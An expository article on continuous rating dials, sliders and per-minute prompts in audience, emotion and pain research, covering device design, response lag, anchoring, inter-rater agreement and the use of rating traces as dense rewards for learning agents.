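# Continuous rating dials and sliders, and their use as reward signals for agents

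## How a continuous rating is made

Continuous rating records how a person's experience changes as it happens. The person (the rater) turns a dial or moves a slider during a film, a speech or a piece of music, and a computer stores the position many times a minute. The stored numbers, in order, are called a trace. Researchers who study emotion, audiences and pain have used this method for decades, and some computer scientists now want to train programs on the traces. The advantage over an ordinary questionnaire is that a trace shows change over time. Winkler and Appel (2024), in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, point out that a retrospective rating, one judgement of the whole thing after it has ended, can be the same for a film that slowly won its viewer over and a film that slowly lost them.

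In *Culture Shapes Empathic Responses to Physical and Social Pain*, participants watched videos of other people, some of them in pain, and turned a dial to show how they themselves felt. The dial controlled a 9-point scale on a computer screen, from very negative (1) to very positive (9). The scale started at its midpoint for each video, and the computer recorded its value every half second, so a two-minute video would produce 240 ratings.

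Suppose someone on screen burns a hand. The viewer first has to see and understand what happened, which is quick for a burn but slower for a remark that only turns cruel at its last word. The viewer's feeling then changes, and may keep building after the event is over. The viewer has to notice this change before reporting it, then decide what number matches the feeling and whether that number is far enough from the current rating to justify moving the dial. Finally, the viewer turns the dial, and the computer records its position at the next sampling time, even if the viewer hasn't finished turning it.

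The response lag is the total delay between an event and the matching change in the trace. It differs between people and between instruments, so researchers usually have to line up several raters' traces before combining them, as Booth and Narayanan (2024) explain in *People make mistakes*.

Of the steps in making a continuous rating, the rater's decision whether to move the dial leaves the least evidence. When the rater does nothing, the computer stores the old number again, so a flat stretch of trace looks the same whether the feeling held steady or the rater forgot the dial. *Do touch that dial* (Lawson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020), a practical guide for audience researchers, describes an extreme case in which a dial that is switched on but not being held keeps transmitting, and its readings stay mixed with the real ones until a researcher finds and deletes them.

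### The devices

Media and audience researchers call the recording of viewers' ratings second by second continuous response measurement. Its standard tool is a hand-held rotary dial, which Lawson and colleagues use. The scale runs from 0 to 100. Everyone starts at 50, which stands for indifference, and the computer collects a number at an interval the researcher picks, such as every second. The researcher reads the same script to every group. In Lawson and colleagues' example, viewers first practise on an unrelated video, then turn the dial left if they do not trust the speaker and right if they do.

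A dial like this stays where the hand leaves it, so holding a rating takes no effort and changing it takes a little. Someone also has to decide where to put neutral between its two ends. In *The who and what of validation*, participants kept their dominant hand on the dial throughout, and the scale ran from 0 to 9 with "Neutral" under 4, leaving four points for feeling bad and five for feeling good. This difference probably matters little for most purposes, but it would matter to anyone comparing the size of good and bad moments.

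A linear slider has much the same properties as a dial, but moves in a straight line. *Full throttle* (Fayn, Willemsen and colleagues, 2021) compared flight-simulator throttle levers, one for each hand, with a mouse that moved a dot around a two-dimensional grid. In one task, the 60 participants had to match two on-screen numbers that changed every four seconds. With the mouse, they started about 12 points further from the target on a 100-point scale and closed the gap more slowly than with the throttles. When only one number changed, the median standard deviation of responses for the other was 4.68 points with the mouse and zero with the throttles. Because the task didn't involve feelings, these errors came only from seeing the numbers and moving the controls, the last steps in making a rating. Mouse-and-grid ratings of real feelings presumably contain them too.

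The mouse has other drawbacks. Raters must look away from the film to see where the dot is, because a mouse, unlike a lever, has no end stops that the hand can feel. The mouse may also shift the level of the ratings as well as blur them. Fayn and colleagues turned a film scene upside down for 25 seconds to confuse their viewers. The group with the mouse reported confusion about 11 points higher than the group with a single throttle, while the group with two throttles matched the single-throttle group almost exactly. With 20 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval runs from 1 to 21 points), and nobody knows how confused the viewers really were, so the result cannot show which device was more accurate.

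Unlike a dial, a joystick with a return spring goes back to the centre as soon as the hand relaxes. Sharma, Castellini and colleagues (2019), in *A dataset of continuous affect annotations and physiological signals for emotion analysis*, chose one so that raters could feel the stick's position from the push of the spring while watching the film. The stick reports its position as a whole number between −26,225 and 26,225, which is more precise than any feeling, and the software rescales it to a score from 0.5 to 9.5.

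*On the moment-to-moment measurement of emotion during person-product interaction* (Laurans, 2011) describes a 40-centimetre wooden box with a round handle that the rater pushes or pulls along a rail. A spring resists more the further the handle travels, so a strong feeling takes a strong push. In a first test, 37 students used it to rate 30 photographs, and the average distance they moved the handle correlated at .90 with the published pleasantness ratings of the same pictures. Rating a photograph takes only one push, however, so this barely tests how well the device records a lasting mood, for which the rater must keep pressing against the spring. Fayn and colleagues suspect that a spring may also pull ratings towards neutral. Ratings in earlier joystick studies did cluster around the centre, but a film that leaves most people unmoved would produce the same pattern.

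Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2019) chose arrow keys for *PAGAN*, a website where volunteers anywhere can rate videos, because the keys need no special equipment. The up key raises the cursor, the down key lowers it, and holding either one makes the cursor accelerate. Raters can turn a dial straight to 80, but with keys they can only move up or down from the current rating, so each rating depends on the previous one even apart from the rater's psychology.

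The simplest method uses no device. A per-minute rating is a number given at fixed intervals, usually every 60 seconds, though clinical studies sometimes use longer intervals. In the colonoscopy trial reported in *Sedation for Colonoscopy Procedures Using Dexmedetomidine Versus Propofol-Fentanyl Infusions*, patients graded their pain from 0 to 10 at the start of the procedure and then every five minutes. The patient's hands stay free, and there is no lever still set to the previous answer, though the patient may remember it. But each question interrupts the patient, and nothing is recorded between questions. A sharp pain that comes and goes in the third minute is recorded only if it affects the answer at the fifth.

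### What the rater judges, and on what scale

People rating the same film with the same dial may be rating either the emotion they feel or the emotion the film contains. Sharma and colleagues stressed to their viewers that they should rate the emotion the videos caused in them, not the emotion in the videos. In *Decreased intersubject synchrony in dynamic valence ratings of sad movie contents*, viewers used a joystick to rate how pleasant or unpleasant the content of the scene was. Half of them pushed the joystick for pleasant and half pulled it, in case one direction comes more naturally. The two kinds of rating can differ, since a viewer can judge a funeral scene as very sad and feel almost nothing. Researchers can sometimes check a rating of something outside the viewer against a true value, but they have no such value for a feeling.

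Researchers next choose how many qualities people will rate at once. Emotion researchers often want two, valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is). In *Do Individual Differences Influence Moment-by-Moment Reports of Emotion Perceived in Music*, listeners rate both by moving a point around a square on the screen, with one quality on each axis. Laurans thinks people can't consciously follow more than a couple of qualities. Lawson and colleagues recommend rating only one, and describe a study of trustworthiness that needed five qualities and had a separate group of 30 viewers rate each.

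There are reasons to have people rate two qualities in the same viewing. Sharma and colleagues argue that rating valence and arousal on separate viewings loses the connection between them. A single scale from bad to good also can't distinguish mixed feelings from no feeling, because someone who feels happy and sad together ends up in the middle, as does someone who feels nothing. Winkler and Appel report that a second quality makes the task harder, but that people get used to it, and that two separate sliders suit them better than a grid. Fayn's group got nearly identical confusion ratings with one throttle and with two, which also supports rating two qualities at once.

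On a scale with fixed ends, a viewer who rates the first frightening scene 100 cannot rate the second any higher. *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (2021) avoids this with an unbounded scale, on which raters can always go higher or lower and need not guess at the start how much room to leave. However, one rater's 40 then has no fixed relation to another's, so the useful information is mostly in the rises and falls within each trace. Melhart and colleagues compared the two kinds of scale with 36 volunteers and found better agreement between raters on the unbounded one, provided the analysis used changes and ignored absolute values. They describe the study as small and exploratory, and it covered three videos of about two minutes each.

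Their unbounded tool also draws the rater's whole trace on the screen as it grows, while the bounded one shows only a mark that fades. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of bounds with the effect of a visible history. A visible history gives raters something to measure the present against, which Melhart and colleagues consider helpful. It can also lead them to rate the graph instead of the film, for example by keeping this peak a little below the last one because they can still see it. Hiding the position removes that temptation but leaves raters with only touch and memory to go by, which is a fair argument for a control they can feel, such as a lever or a spring.

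The sampling rate, finally, varies by a factor of about ten thousand across these studies:

| Study | How people rate | Time between stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fayn and colleagues | two throttles | 17 to 33 milliseconds |
| Sharma and colleagues | sprung joystick | 50 milliseconds |
| *Decreased intersubject synchrony in dynamic valence ratings of sad movie contents* | joystick | 250 milliseconds |
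| *Culture Shapes Empathic Responses to Physical and Social Pain* | dial | half a second |
| Lawson and colleagues | dial | one second, as an example |
| *The who and what of validation* | dial | 10-second segments |
| *Sedation for Colonoscopy Procedures Using Dexmedetomidine Versus Propofol-Fentanyl Infusions* | answer to a question | five minutes |

The highest sampling rates in the table provide less information than they seem to. People's feelings and hand movements don't change 20 separate times a second, so neighbouring values in a joystick trace are mostly copies of each other. A high rate does help show exactly when a movement began.

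### The rating as a formula

Most of this fits in one line:

$$y_t = f(e_{t-k},\; y_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the rating stored at step $t$, and $e$ is the experience, either the rater's feeling or the quality they are judging. The lag $k$ is counted in steps, so if a rating is stored every half second, $k = 4$ means that each rating reflects the experience of two seconds earlier. The formula includes the previous rating, $y_{t-1}$, because people adjust from where the dial already is, an effect called anchoring. The function $f$ describes how this particular rater turns an experience into a position on the device, including the effects of the device itself, such as the ends of the scale and the drag of a spring towards the centre. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ covers everything else, such as a slip of the hand or a moment's inattention.

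The simplest version of $f$ is a weighted average,

$$y_t = (1-a)\,e_{t-k} + a\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

with a weight $a$ between 0 (no anchoring) and 1 (the dial never moves). Take $a = 0.5$, no lag and no noise, and let the experience climb from 5 through 6 and 7 to 8 and then come back down the same way. With the dial starting at 5, the ratings are 5, 5.5, 6.25 and 7.13 on the way up, then 7.06, 6.53 and 5.77 on the way down. An experience of exactly 6 gets 5.5 the first time and 6.53 the second. This is hysteresis, the same level getting a different rating depending on whether the rater reached it from below or from above, and here anchoring alone produces it. Lag can produce it as well: set $a = 0$ and $k = 1$, and the same 6 gets a 5 going up and a 7 coming down. Shifting the trace back by one step repairs the second case and not the first. A feeling may also have a real memory of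 its own, so that relief from a severe pain feels better than a mild pain that never got worse. In that case the difference is in $e$, and the rating is right to show it.

The weight $a$ on the previous rating depends on the time between ratings. At 20 ratings a second, the previous rating is 50 milliseconds old and the hand has hardly moved, so $a$ is close to 1 for reasons unrelated to judgement. At one rating a minute, any remaining influence of the previous rating comes from remembering it. Estimates of $a$ from studies with different sampling rates therefore cannot be compared directly.

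Reactivity occurs when the act of rating changes $e$ itself. A viewer who must keep asking "how do I feel now?" may feel differently from one who just watches. The trace could then follow $e$ perfectly and still be a poor record of how the film affects people who watch without rating it.

Booth and Narayanan dispute the common assumption that $\varepsilon$ is random and centred on zero, and so cancels out when several raters are averaged. In an experiment they describe, people rated the intensity of a plain colour, which the experimenters knew exactly, and the averaged, time-aligned trace correlated with the true intensity at as little as .906. That is high by most standards, but few rating tasks are easier. Booth and Narayanan also cite evidence that raters' errors follow a shared pattern. Averaging does not remove shared errors, which strictly speaking belong in $f$.

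### A trace as a reward

An agent, in the sense that matters here, is a program that acts step by step and learns from reward, a number that it receives as it acts. It tries to choose actions that make the return large. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,j} R_{t+j+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If it is 0.9, the next reward counts in full and the reward ten steps after that counts for about a third of its value. In the treasure hunt in *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), an agent earns 10 for reaching the treasure and loses 1 at every step. Until it finds the treasure, good and bad turns earn the same reward. A dense reward label is a reward value attached to every step of behaviour, so that a good turn scores better immediately.

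Writing a rule that gives a reward for every step takes expertise and a lot of trial and error, but a person who could never program the agent can often see that it is going the wrong way. A continuous trace of that person's opinion has a number for every step. Zhang and colleagues have the person hover a mouse over a window while watching, turn each position into a reward, and add it to the game's own reward. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes the same arrangement with ratings from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues use one constant delay across all their studies, which sets $k$ in the formula above by assumption and leaves the influence of $y_{t-1}$ in the reward.

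## Dials in emotion research, audience research and pain studies

Most of the evidence that the ratings in a trace are meaningful comes from audience research, emotion research and pain studies. Researchers in these three fields ask raters different questions and have checked the answers differently.

### Audience research

Continuous rating began in radio. In the late 1930s the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton, an executive at the broadcaster CBS, developed the Program Analyzer to find out which parts of a programme listeners liked. Listeners pressed buttons while the programme played, and the researchers combined their presses into a graph. The early machines had three buttons according to Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, but two, for good and bad impressions, according to Maier (2013), in *Assessing reception and individual responses to media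 messages*.

In what audience researchers call reset mode, a button registers a reaction only while the rater presses it, and the record then returns to zero. In latched mode, a dial stays where the rater leaves it. Maier describes the trade-offs between buttons and dials. Button presses mark the moments when a rater felt strongly enough to act, and a rater can handle several buttons at once, such as a good and a bad one for each of two candidates, but a press doesn't record strength. A dial records strength every second, but raters can manage two dials at most and have to weigh all their impressions against each other to choose one setting.

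Later versions of the Program Analyzer had a dial with nine or 100 points, and the Perception Analyzer, a leading brand in dial groups today, developed from them. Lawson and colleagues put its price at $20,000 to $25,000 with 30 dials, and a typical group has about 25 people or fewer. They recommend clips of 30 seconds to three minutes. Election debates, the best-known use, run far longer, and raters may tire of the dial.

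Advertisers use larger groups as well. In 2018 the polling company Morning Consult had nearly 2,000 people rate a Nike commercial featuring Colin Kaepernick, an American football player who had knelt during the national anthem to protest against racial oppression. The ratings of different groups diverged when Kaepernick appeared on screen. In 1981 the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which funded American public television, compared two electronic rating systems with ordinary discussion groups for testing television pilots. People in a discussion can explain their reactions, but assertive members sway the others, and by the end people may have forgotten brief reactions. *Continual Response Measurement* (Baggaley, 1987) reports that the Corporation concluded producers would do best to use both methods.

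Baggaley also describes a panel of about two dozen people in St John's, Newfoundland, who watched the 1980 debate between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan at home with portable button units. They indicated who was winning the most votes at each moment, and a computer sampled their answers every four seconds. For the first four minutes, most of them chose Carter or "don't know". Answers for Reagan began to increase in the fifth minute and rose sharply in the nineteenth, when he discussed Carter's economic record. The question asked the panel to guess what other voters thought, so their answers do not show whom they themselves preferred.

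In June 2007 CNN put a graph of a dial group's real-time ratings under its online video of a primary debate, and it used such graphs more widely in the 2008 and 2012 campaigns. These groups usually have fewer than 100 people, chosen by loose criteria such as being undecided voters in Ohio. The graph may also have swayed the 9.2 million viewers of one 2008 debate. Dial ratings can still correct guesses about how an audience reacted. In a 2005 German debate, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder declared his love for his wife, Doris Schröder-Köpf, and commentators thought this had moved viewers strongly. Maier cites real-time ratings in which it made no special impression.

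The American pollster Frank Luntz's firm, which sells dial groups, has advertised that its use of instant responses "guarantees perfection". Dan Schill and Rita Kirk, two communication professors who helped persuade CNN to use dials, made the milder claim that a large body of research had found strong reliability and validity. Mitchell examined the eleven studies they cited. In one, Baggaley warns that both are "open to question". In another, from 1940, the advertising executive Horace Schwerin favored the Program Analyzer but thought the sample too small for firm conclusions. All eleven tested the method in controlled settings, and none tested a live graph on a television screen.

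Maier reports more useful coefficients, from two research teams that recorded reactions to the same broadcast, the second debate of the 2002 German election campaign. One team used buttons and the other used dials. The two records correlated at .39 across the whole debate and at up to .69 at key moments. A correlation of .39 means that either record accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. But the records would differ even if the viewers had reacted identically, because people use buttons and dials differently. A viewer won over by a candidate in the tenth minute might press the good button once, but turn a dial up and leave it there. The two teams also had different viewers. So .39 is a poor guide to how well two groups with the same dials would agree, which is what users of dial groups need to know.

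Maier also gives two reasons to think that the ratings measure opinion. Party supporters rated their own candidate well above the opponent, and viewers' verdicts on who had won closely but not perfectly matched the reactions they had recorded during the debate. These results show that raters moved the controls deliberately and in the right direction, but they aren't evidence of good timing, because a trace that ran ten seconds late throughout would have almost the same average. Maier thinks the match with the verdicts was imperfect because an average gives every second equal weight, while viewers naming a winner count some exchanges more than others.

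Even a perfectly timed trace can be ambiguous. Baggaley showed 19 high-school students a film about the Canadian seal hunt, and when a hunter killed a seal on screen, the number pressing the "good" button fell by half. The drop was largest among the girls, and the researchers first took it for squeamishness. But most of the girls came from sealing families and approved of the hunt. They disliked the film showing the killing to the general public, who might think their fathers barbarous. The students confirmed this in a discussion the next morning. The explanation rests on four girls, so it's weak evidence about sealing families, but it illustrates the ambiguity. A program that received that drop as a reward could not distinguish disapproval of the killing from disapproval of the film.

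The rating task can also be too hard. Baggaley gave Newfoundland fishermen four buttons from "good" to "poor", and told them that each setting would hold until they pressed another. They mostly used the two end buttons, and pressed "good" repeatedly, apparently to mark moments they liked. A second group had only two buttons and had to hold one down for as long as it applied, which they did without trouble, sometimes for minutes. Baggaley also thinks people are more likely to overshoot or undershoot with dials than with buttons, though his article gives no figures.

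### Emotion research

Because it is hard to argue with a spouse and turn a dial at the same time, the American psychologists Levenson and Gottman had couples talk first and rate their feelings afterwards. In the procedure that the Gottman Institute describes, each couple discussed the events of the day and then a problem in their marriage, while instruments recorded heart rate and other bodily measures. Each spouse later came back alone, watched a video of the conversation and turned a 9-point dial, with neutral at the centre, to show how they had felt during it. A computer stored the average rating for every 10 seconds.

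Rating a conversation afterward from video leaves it undisturbed, but the rater is then remembering a feeling and may also be having a new one. Someone who regrets a cruel remark might rate that moment worse than it felt at the time. The 10-second averages also blend the ratings of a hurtful sentence with those of whatever came just before and after it.

In 1983 Levenson and Gottman reported that physiological linkage alone, the degree to which two spouses' bodily measures rose and fell together, accounted for 60% of the variance in couples' marital satisfaction. They used the dial to measure whether spouses returned each other's good and bad feelings, and it was among the measures that explained some further variance. The Gottman Institute adds that the dial ratings "predicted" changes in satisfaction (the quotation marks are the Institute's). The study had 30 couples and many measures,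 and such studies tend to produce larger correlations than a new sample would.

Levenson and Ruef (1992), in *Empathy*, had 31 people watch 15-minute conversations between spouses and turn a dial to show how they thought one of the spouses was feeling. The researchers scored each observer's accuracy against the ratings that spouse had earlier given of their own feelings. Observers judged negative feelings most accurately when their own bodily measures moved in step with the spouse's. This design gives a rating of someone else's feelings something like a correct answer, although the spouse's own rating may have faults.

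Ruef and Levenson later wrote a handbook chapter on the instrument, the affect rating dial. Winkler and Appel cite the chapter when noting that people find continuous rating of one quality manageable after a short time to get used to it. Music researchers at Florida State University built their own dial, the Continuous Response Digital Interface. A listener turns a pointer over an arc, and a computer stores its position as a number from 0 to 255. Researchers can relabel the arc, so the same dial can record ratings of musical tension in one study and enjoyment in another.

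The fullest recent figures on agreement between raters come from *A naturalistic database for understanding individual differences in affective responses* (Liebenthal, Girard and colleagues, 2026). Over video calls, 108 adults watched up to 22 clips from well-known films, each two to seven minutes long. They rated how each clip made them feel from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), and the software recorded the rating 30 times a second. After each clip they also rated ten specific feelings, such as "inspired" and "upset", for the whole clip. For the analysis, the researchers kept one value per second and dropped the first ten seconds of each clip to allow viewers time to settle in.

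For every clip but one, the average trace had a reliability above .94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That describes the average of about 100 people, which can be reliable even when the individuals are not. If $r_1$ is the reliability of one person's trace, the reliability of the average of $k$ people's traces is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

With $k = 100$, an $r_1$ of only .14 gives .94. The correlation between one person's trace and the average of everyone else's is a more direct measure for individuals, and it was typically .72. Squaring this gives .52, so the rest of the group accounts for about half of the variation in a typical person's trace. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the calculation leaves out several outliers, including two raters whose traces hardly followed the group.

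Liebenthal and colleagues also divided the variation in the ratings by source. Differences between clips made up 41%, since almost everyone rates a grim clip low throughout. Differences between segments of the same clip made up 13%, and these matter more for a program that has to learn from each moment. Individual reactions to particular clips made up 20%, and the tendency of some people to rate everything higher made up 4%. Some of the remaining variation may be real feeling that other viewers didn't share, but these figures don't separate it from noise.

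The traces were only weakly related to the ratings people gave after the clips. People whose traces were more positive on average gave somewhat higher ratings for positive feelings ($r = .35$) and somewhat lower ones for negative feelings ($r = -.29$). Liebenthal and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture different aspects of emotion. The questions did differ, since the questionnaire counts "alert" as a positive feeling, and a viewer of *The Silence of the Lambs* could easily feel very alert while holding the dial at −3. But noise in either measure would also lower the correlations, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

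Men's traces were slightly more positive than women's, by 0.23 points on average, while the later overall ratings showed no clear difference between the sexes. The gap in the traces came from particular moments in particular clips.

### Pain

Pain researchers adopted the rating dial from studies of couples. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman studied 682 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel. Patients could use a hand-held device to move a marker on a picture of a thermometer, from "no pain" to "extreme pain", or tell an assistant where to put it. Starting 30 seconds into the procedure, a computer prompted them for a rating every 60 seconds and converted the marker's position into a score from 0 to 10. In an earlier study, Redelmeier and Kahneman had recorded the pain of 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients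 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves.

The table gives the scores of the 345 patients in the 2003 study who had the ordinary procedure. The last column covers patients in both halves of the trial and shows how well each score correlated with their rating of total discomfort after the drugs had worn off.

| Part of the procedure | Mean score | Standard deviation between patients | Correlation with later rating |
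|---|---|---|---|
| First three minutes | 3.7 | 2.5 | .32 |
| Middle three minutes | 3.8 | 3.0 | .40 |
| Last three minutes | 2.5 | 2.4 | .33 |
| Worst moment | 8.1 | 2.3 | .44 |
| Whole procedure | 3.7 | 2.0 | .56 |

The worst moment scored more than twice as high as the average, so the pain came in peaks. Patients' averages also varied widely. If they followed a bell curve, about two thirds of patients would have averaged between 1.7 and 5.7. Some of this spread reflects real differences in pain, because some procedures hurt more than others. Some of it must come from how people use the scale, and the scores alone don't show how much. About nine in ten patients had taken painkillers or sedatives, which may have dulled their reports as well as their pain.

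Averaging these scores depends on several assumptions. Kahneman and Riis's *Living, and thinking about it* lists conditions for adding up momentary reports, including that people can tell good moments from bad, that they can rank intensities correctly, and that one person's 6 is comparable with another's. Every moment must also count equally, and the order of the feelings must not matter. (The order of events still can, since playing tennis straight after a rich lunch feels worse than playing before it.) If these conditions hold, researchers can usually rank experiences by their average score. Treating an 8 as exactly twice as bad as a 4 requires further conditions. An agent that adds up its rewards needs similar conditions, because the sum depends on the size of the gaps between ratings as well as their order.

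The trial's second part gives stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the experience itself. In a random half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which should hurt less than the movement before it. The patients did not know who received this treatment. The two groups gave similar ratings for the start, the middle and the worst moment, but in the last three minutes the treated group averaged 1.7 and the others 2.5.

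Participants in these studies later judged an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and gave little weight to how long it had lasted. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) reports the same result with film clips.

Laboratory experiments give researchers control over the stimulus. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993), participants held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. They reported their discomfort on a moving scale throughout. Because researchers know the temperature at every second, they can check that the trace starts to fall soon after the water begins to warm. Nobody knows how much the water should hurt, so they can check the direction and timing of the trace but not its height.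 *Combining Experiences Over Time* varied both the length of a painful stimulus and the pattern of its rises and falls. Reporting the pain as it happened also affected the overall ratings participants gave afterwards. Other experiments raise and lower the heat on the skin to see whether the same temperature gets the same rating when the heat is rising as when it is falling.

### One number a minute or a steady trace

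If patients rate their pain every 60 seconds, a 15-second cramp has a one in four chance of being under way at the moment of a rating, and such cramps are common enough for this to matter. *Patient pain during colonoscopy* (2002) used magnetic imaging to see how the colonoscope lay in the bowel during episodes of pain, which can occur when loops in the instrument stretch the bowel. Patients may compensate for missed cramps by reporting the worst pain of the last minute, but their ratings then place the pain at the wrong time.

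Gaps between prompts distort the average rating less than the maximum. Over 27 prompts, roughly the number in an ordinary colonoscopy, some prompts coincide with a cramp and others just miss one, so the errors partly cancel in the average. The highest of the 27 ratings can understate the peak but not overstate it, because the true worst moment is at least as bad as any moment the computer asked about.

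A continuous dial can record a brief cramp if the patient manages to turn it while the cramp lasts, but it is more likely to miss slow changes. If discomfort rises by a fifth of a point each minute, the patient has no obvious moment to turn the dial and may leave it unchanged for ten minutes. A prompt to give a rating makes the patient reconsider. It also makes an unchanged rating easier to interpret, since an attentive patient who answers "4" twice has considered the question twice.

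Response lag matters little when people rate once a minute, because a delay of two or three seconds is small compared with the 60 seconds between ratings. In a continuous trace, the same delay can attach a rating to the wrong scene. Anchoring on the previous rating is harder to avoid. Unlike patients who answer aloud, the colonoscopy patients used a marker on a screen, which presumably stayed where they had left it, so they would have seen their last rating when prompted for the next. A dial avoids the interruptions of per-minute prompts but takes a little attention throughout.

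People sometimes have to look at a dial while using it. Maier asked students who had rated a televised debate whether they often had to look at the control to make sure of their rating, on a scale from −2 (no) to +2 (yes). Dial users averaged 0.2 and button users −0.7. The difference mostly disappeared in a second experiment with a more heated debate. It may depend on the material or be due to chance, since each group had between 22 and 39 people.

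For an agent, the most important difference is the amount of feedback. A program that acts twice a second takes 120 actions for every per-minute rating, and it's impossible to tell from the rating alone which of them led to it.

### What agreement can show

Agreement between raters shows that something in the film affects the ratings, not only one viewer's mood. The ratings can still be wrong, because raters can share an error, such as responding three seconds late. Viewers may also agree because they know which scene is meant to be sad, whatever they feel. Disagreement isn't always error. Supporters of rival candidates give opposite ratings to the same sentence in a debate, and both can be reporting their opinions accurately.

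Raters judging someone else's feelings can also agree closely and still be wrong. *Clinician-reported Gloucester Comfort Scale scores underestimate patient discomfort and pain during colonoscopy* compared staff scores with patients' own reports at two Dutch centres. The staff scores were often too low. The patients answered after the procedure, some of them weeks later, so the comparison does not show when during the procedure the staff misjudged their discomfort.

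A second viewing tests whether one person's ratings repeat. Winkler and Appel cite a 2005 study by Mauss and colleagues, whose participants watched a film again and rated how they remembered feeling the first time. These ratings of sadness and amusement correlated strongly with those they gave during the first viewing. Baggaley's 96 children, aged three to six, pressed a smile or a frown button for cartoon characters and puppets, and their responses to each character stayed consistent over repeated showings, although Baggaley doubts the answers of the three-year-olds. Random dial-turning could not produce such results, but a viewer who finds the same joke funny again will produce a similar trace even if neither trace matches the strength of the feeling. Slow hand movements and a reluctance to use the ends of the scale will also recur. If the two traces differ, it may be because the viewer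 now knows the ending. The couples in Levenson and Gottman's studies rated their conversation only while watching the video, so there is no first trace to compare.

Physiological measures do not depend on raters' opinions of their own feelings, but they measure something narrower. According to Winkler and Appel, skin conductance rises with arousal because sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and it cannot separate one emotion from another. A viewer's skin conductance may rise at a murder and again at a reunion, while a valence dial should move down for the murder and up for the reunion. A perfectly accurate valence trace could therefore have almost no correlation with skin conductance. Skin conductance also responds to novelty and deep breathing, and in about one person in ten it doesn't vary at all. Software that reads facial expressions detects happiness better than anger, fear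 or sadness, and it may classify a concentrating person's face as angry.

Skin conductance is more useful for checking timing, because it can change before the viewer has noticed a feeling, chosen a number and moved a hand. A sudden rise just before the dial moves is good evidence that the viewer reacted at about that moment, but it doesn't show whether the dial should have gone to 5 or 7.

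## Response lag

Response lag is usually between one and six seconds, which is long compared with many of the things people rate. In the recordings used for *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues, 2022), the average laugh lasted 1.14 seconds. In the conversations studied in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators* (Mariooryad and Busso, 2013), half of all speaking turns were shorter than 2.76 seconds, and raters took a little over three seconds on average to react. With a lag that long, the rating of one remark is often recorded against the next one.

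### Where the time goes

The lag $k$ in the formula for a rating is the sum of the times that the rater needs to notice, appraise, decide and move:

$$k = k_{\text{notice}} + k_{\text{appraise}} + k_{\text{decide}} + k_{\text{move}}$$

It is hard to time these four separately while someone watches a film, but a few experiments strip some of them out.

Fayn and colleagues compared throttle levers with a mouse using a number-matching task that required almost no appraisal and had a known correct setting at every moment. The two numbers were labelled "interest" and "confusion" only to show participants which control went with which number. Every four seconds, one or both numbers changed. When both changed, they moved in the same or opposite directions, by equal or unequal amounts. After a minute's practice on a different series, every participant did the task with both devices, some starting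 with the throttles and others with the mouse. For each second, the researchers measured the distance between the participant's settings and the two numbers, then modelled how this error shrank in the four seconds after each change.

At the moment of a change, the mouse did 12 points worse than the throttles (confidence interval 9.79 to 14.29), and the gap grew by 2.89 points a second (2.14 to 3.64) until the next number appeared. Participants also rated the mouse as more difficult (median 5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.25 for the throttles), and 93.5% preferred the throttles.

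These errors are in points and can't be cleanly converted to seconds, because a setting can be wrong if the hand moved late or if it moved to the wrong place. A mouse with no end stops makes both more likely. The numbers also changed exactly every four seconds, so participants could prepare for each change, which they couldn't do with a film. But with the same people and the same numbers, the device alone made a large difference, so a lag measured with one device may be wrong for another.

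Vargas-Quiros and colleagues had 48 people hold down a key to mark laughter. In a simpler test, the same people held down the key whenever they could see a circle, which appeared on screen at random intervals. Their key presses started and stopped at similar times for the circle, but the timing varied much more for laughter. It varied more at the ends of laughs than at the beginnings, because laughs often trail off into speech. People agreed better when they could hear the laugh than when they had only silent video. Since the people and the key were the same in both tasks, most of the extra variation must come from different judgments of when a laugh starts and stops, which correcting for reaction time would not remove.

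Appraisal time depends on the material. In *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019) trained a network to predict ratings of emotion from recorded speech, and varied the longest delay it could use. For speech in general, predictions improved as this limit rose to 7.5 seconds. For the parts with laughter, predictions of arousal got worse once the limit passed 2.5 seconds, and predictions of valence once it passed 1.5 seconds. Laughter is easy to recognise, so raters presumably respond to it sooner. The delay also depends on the rater's age and concentration, according to earlier work cited in the paper.

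Raters add further delay when they wait to move the dial or slider until a change seems big enough. They respond quickly to a sudden outburst but very slowly to a gradual shift in mood, and they don't respond at all to some changes that stay below their threshold. Mariooryad and Busso picked five moments of obvious emotion for six raters to react to on two scales, which should have produced 60 reactions, but five were missing.

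### Measured lags

Mariooryad and Busso measured response lag at five moments in videos of people talking to an operator who played one of four characters (happy, gloomy, angry or pragmatic). Raters had tracked each person's emotions by moving a mouse cursor while watching. Mariooryad and Busso went through the traces by eye and noted when each rater responded. The average lag was 3.18 seconds for arousal and 3.45 seconds for valence.

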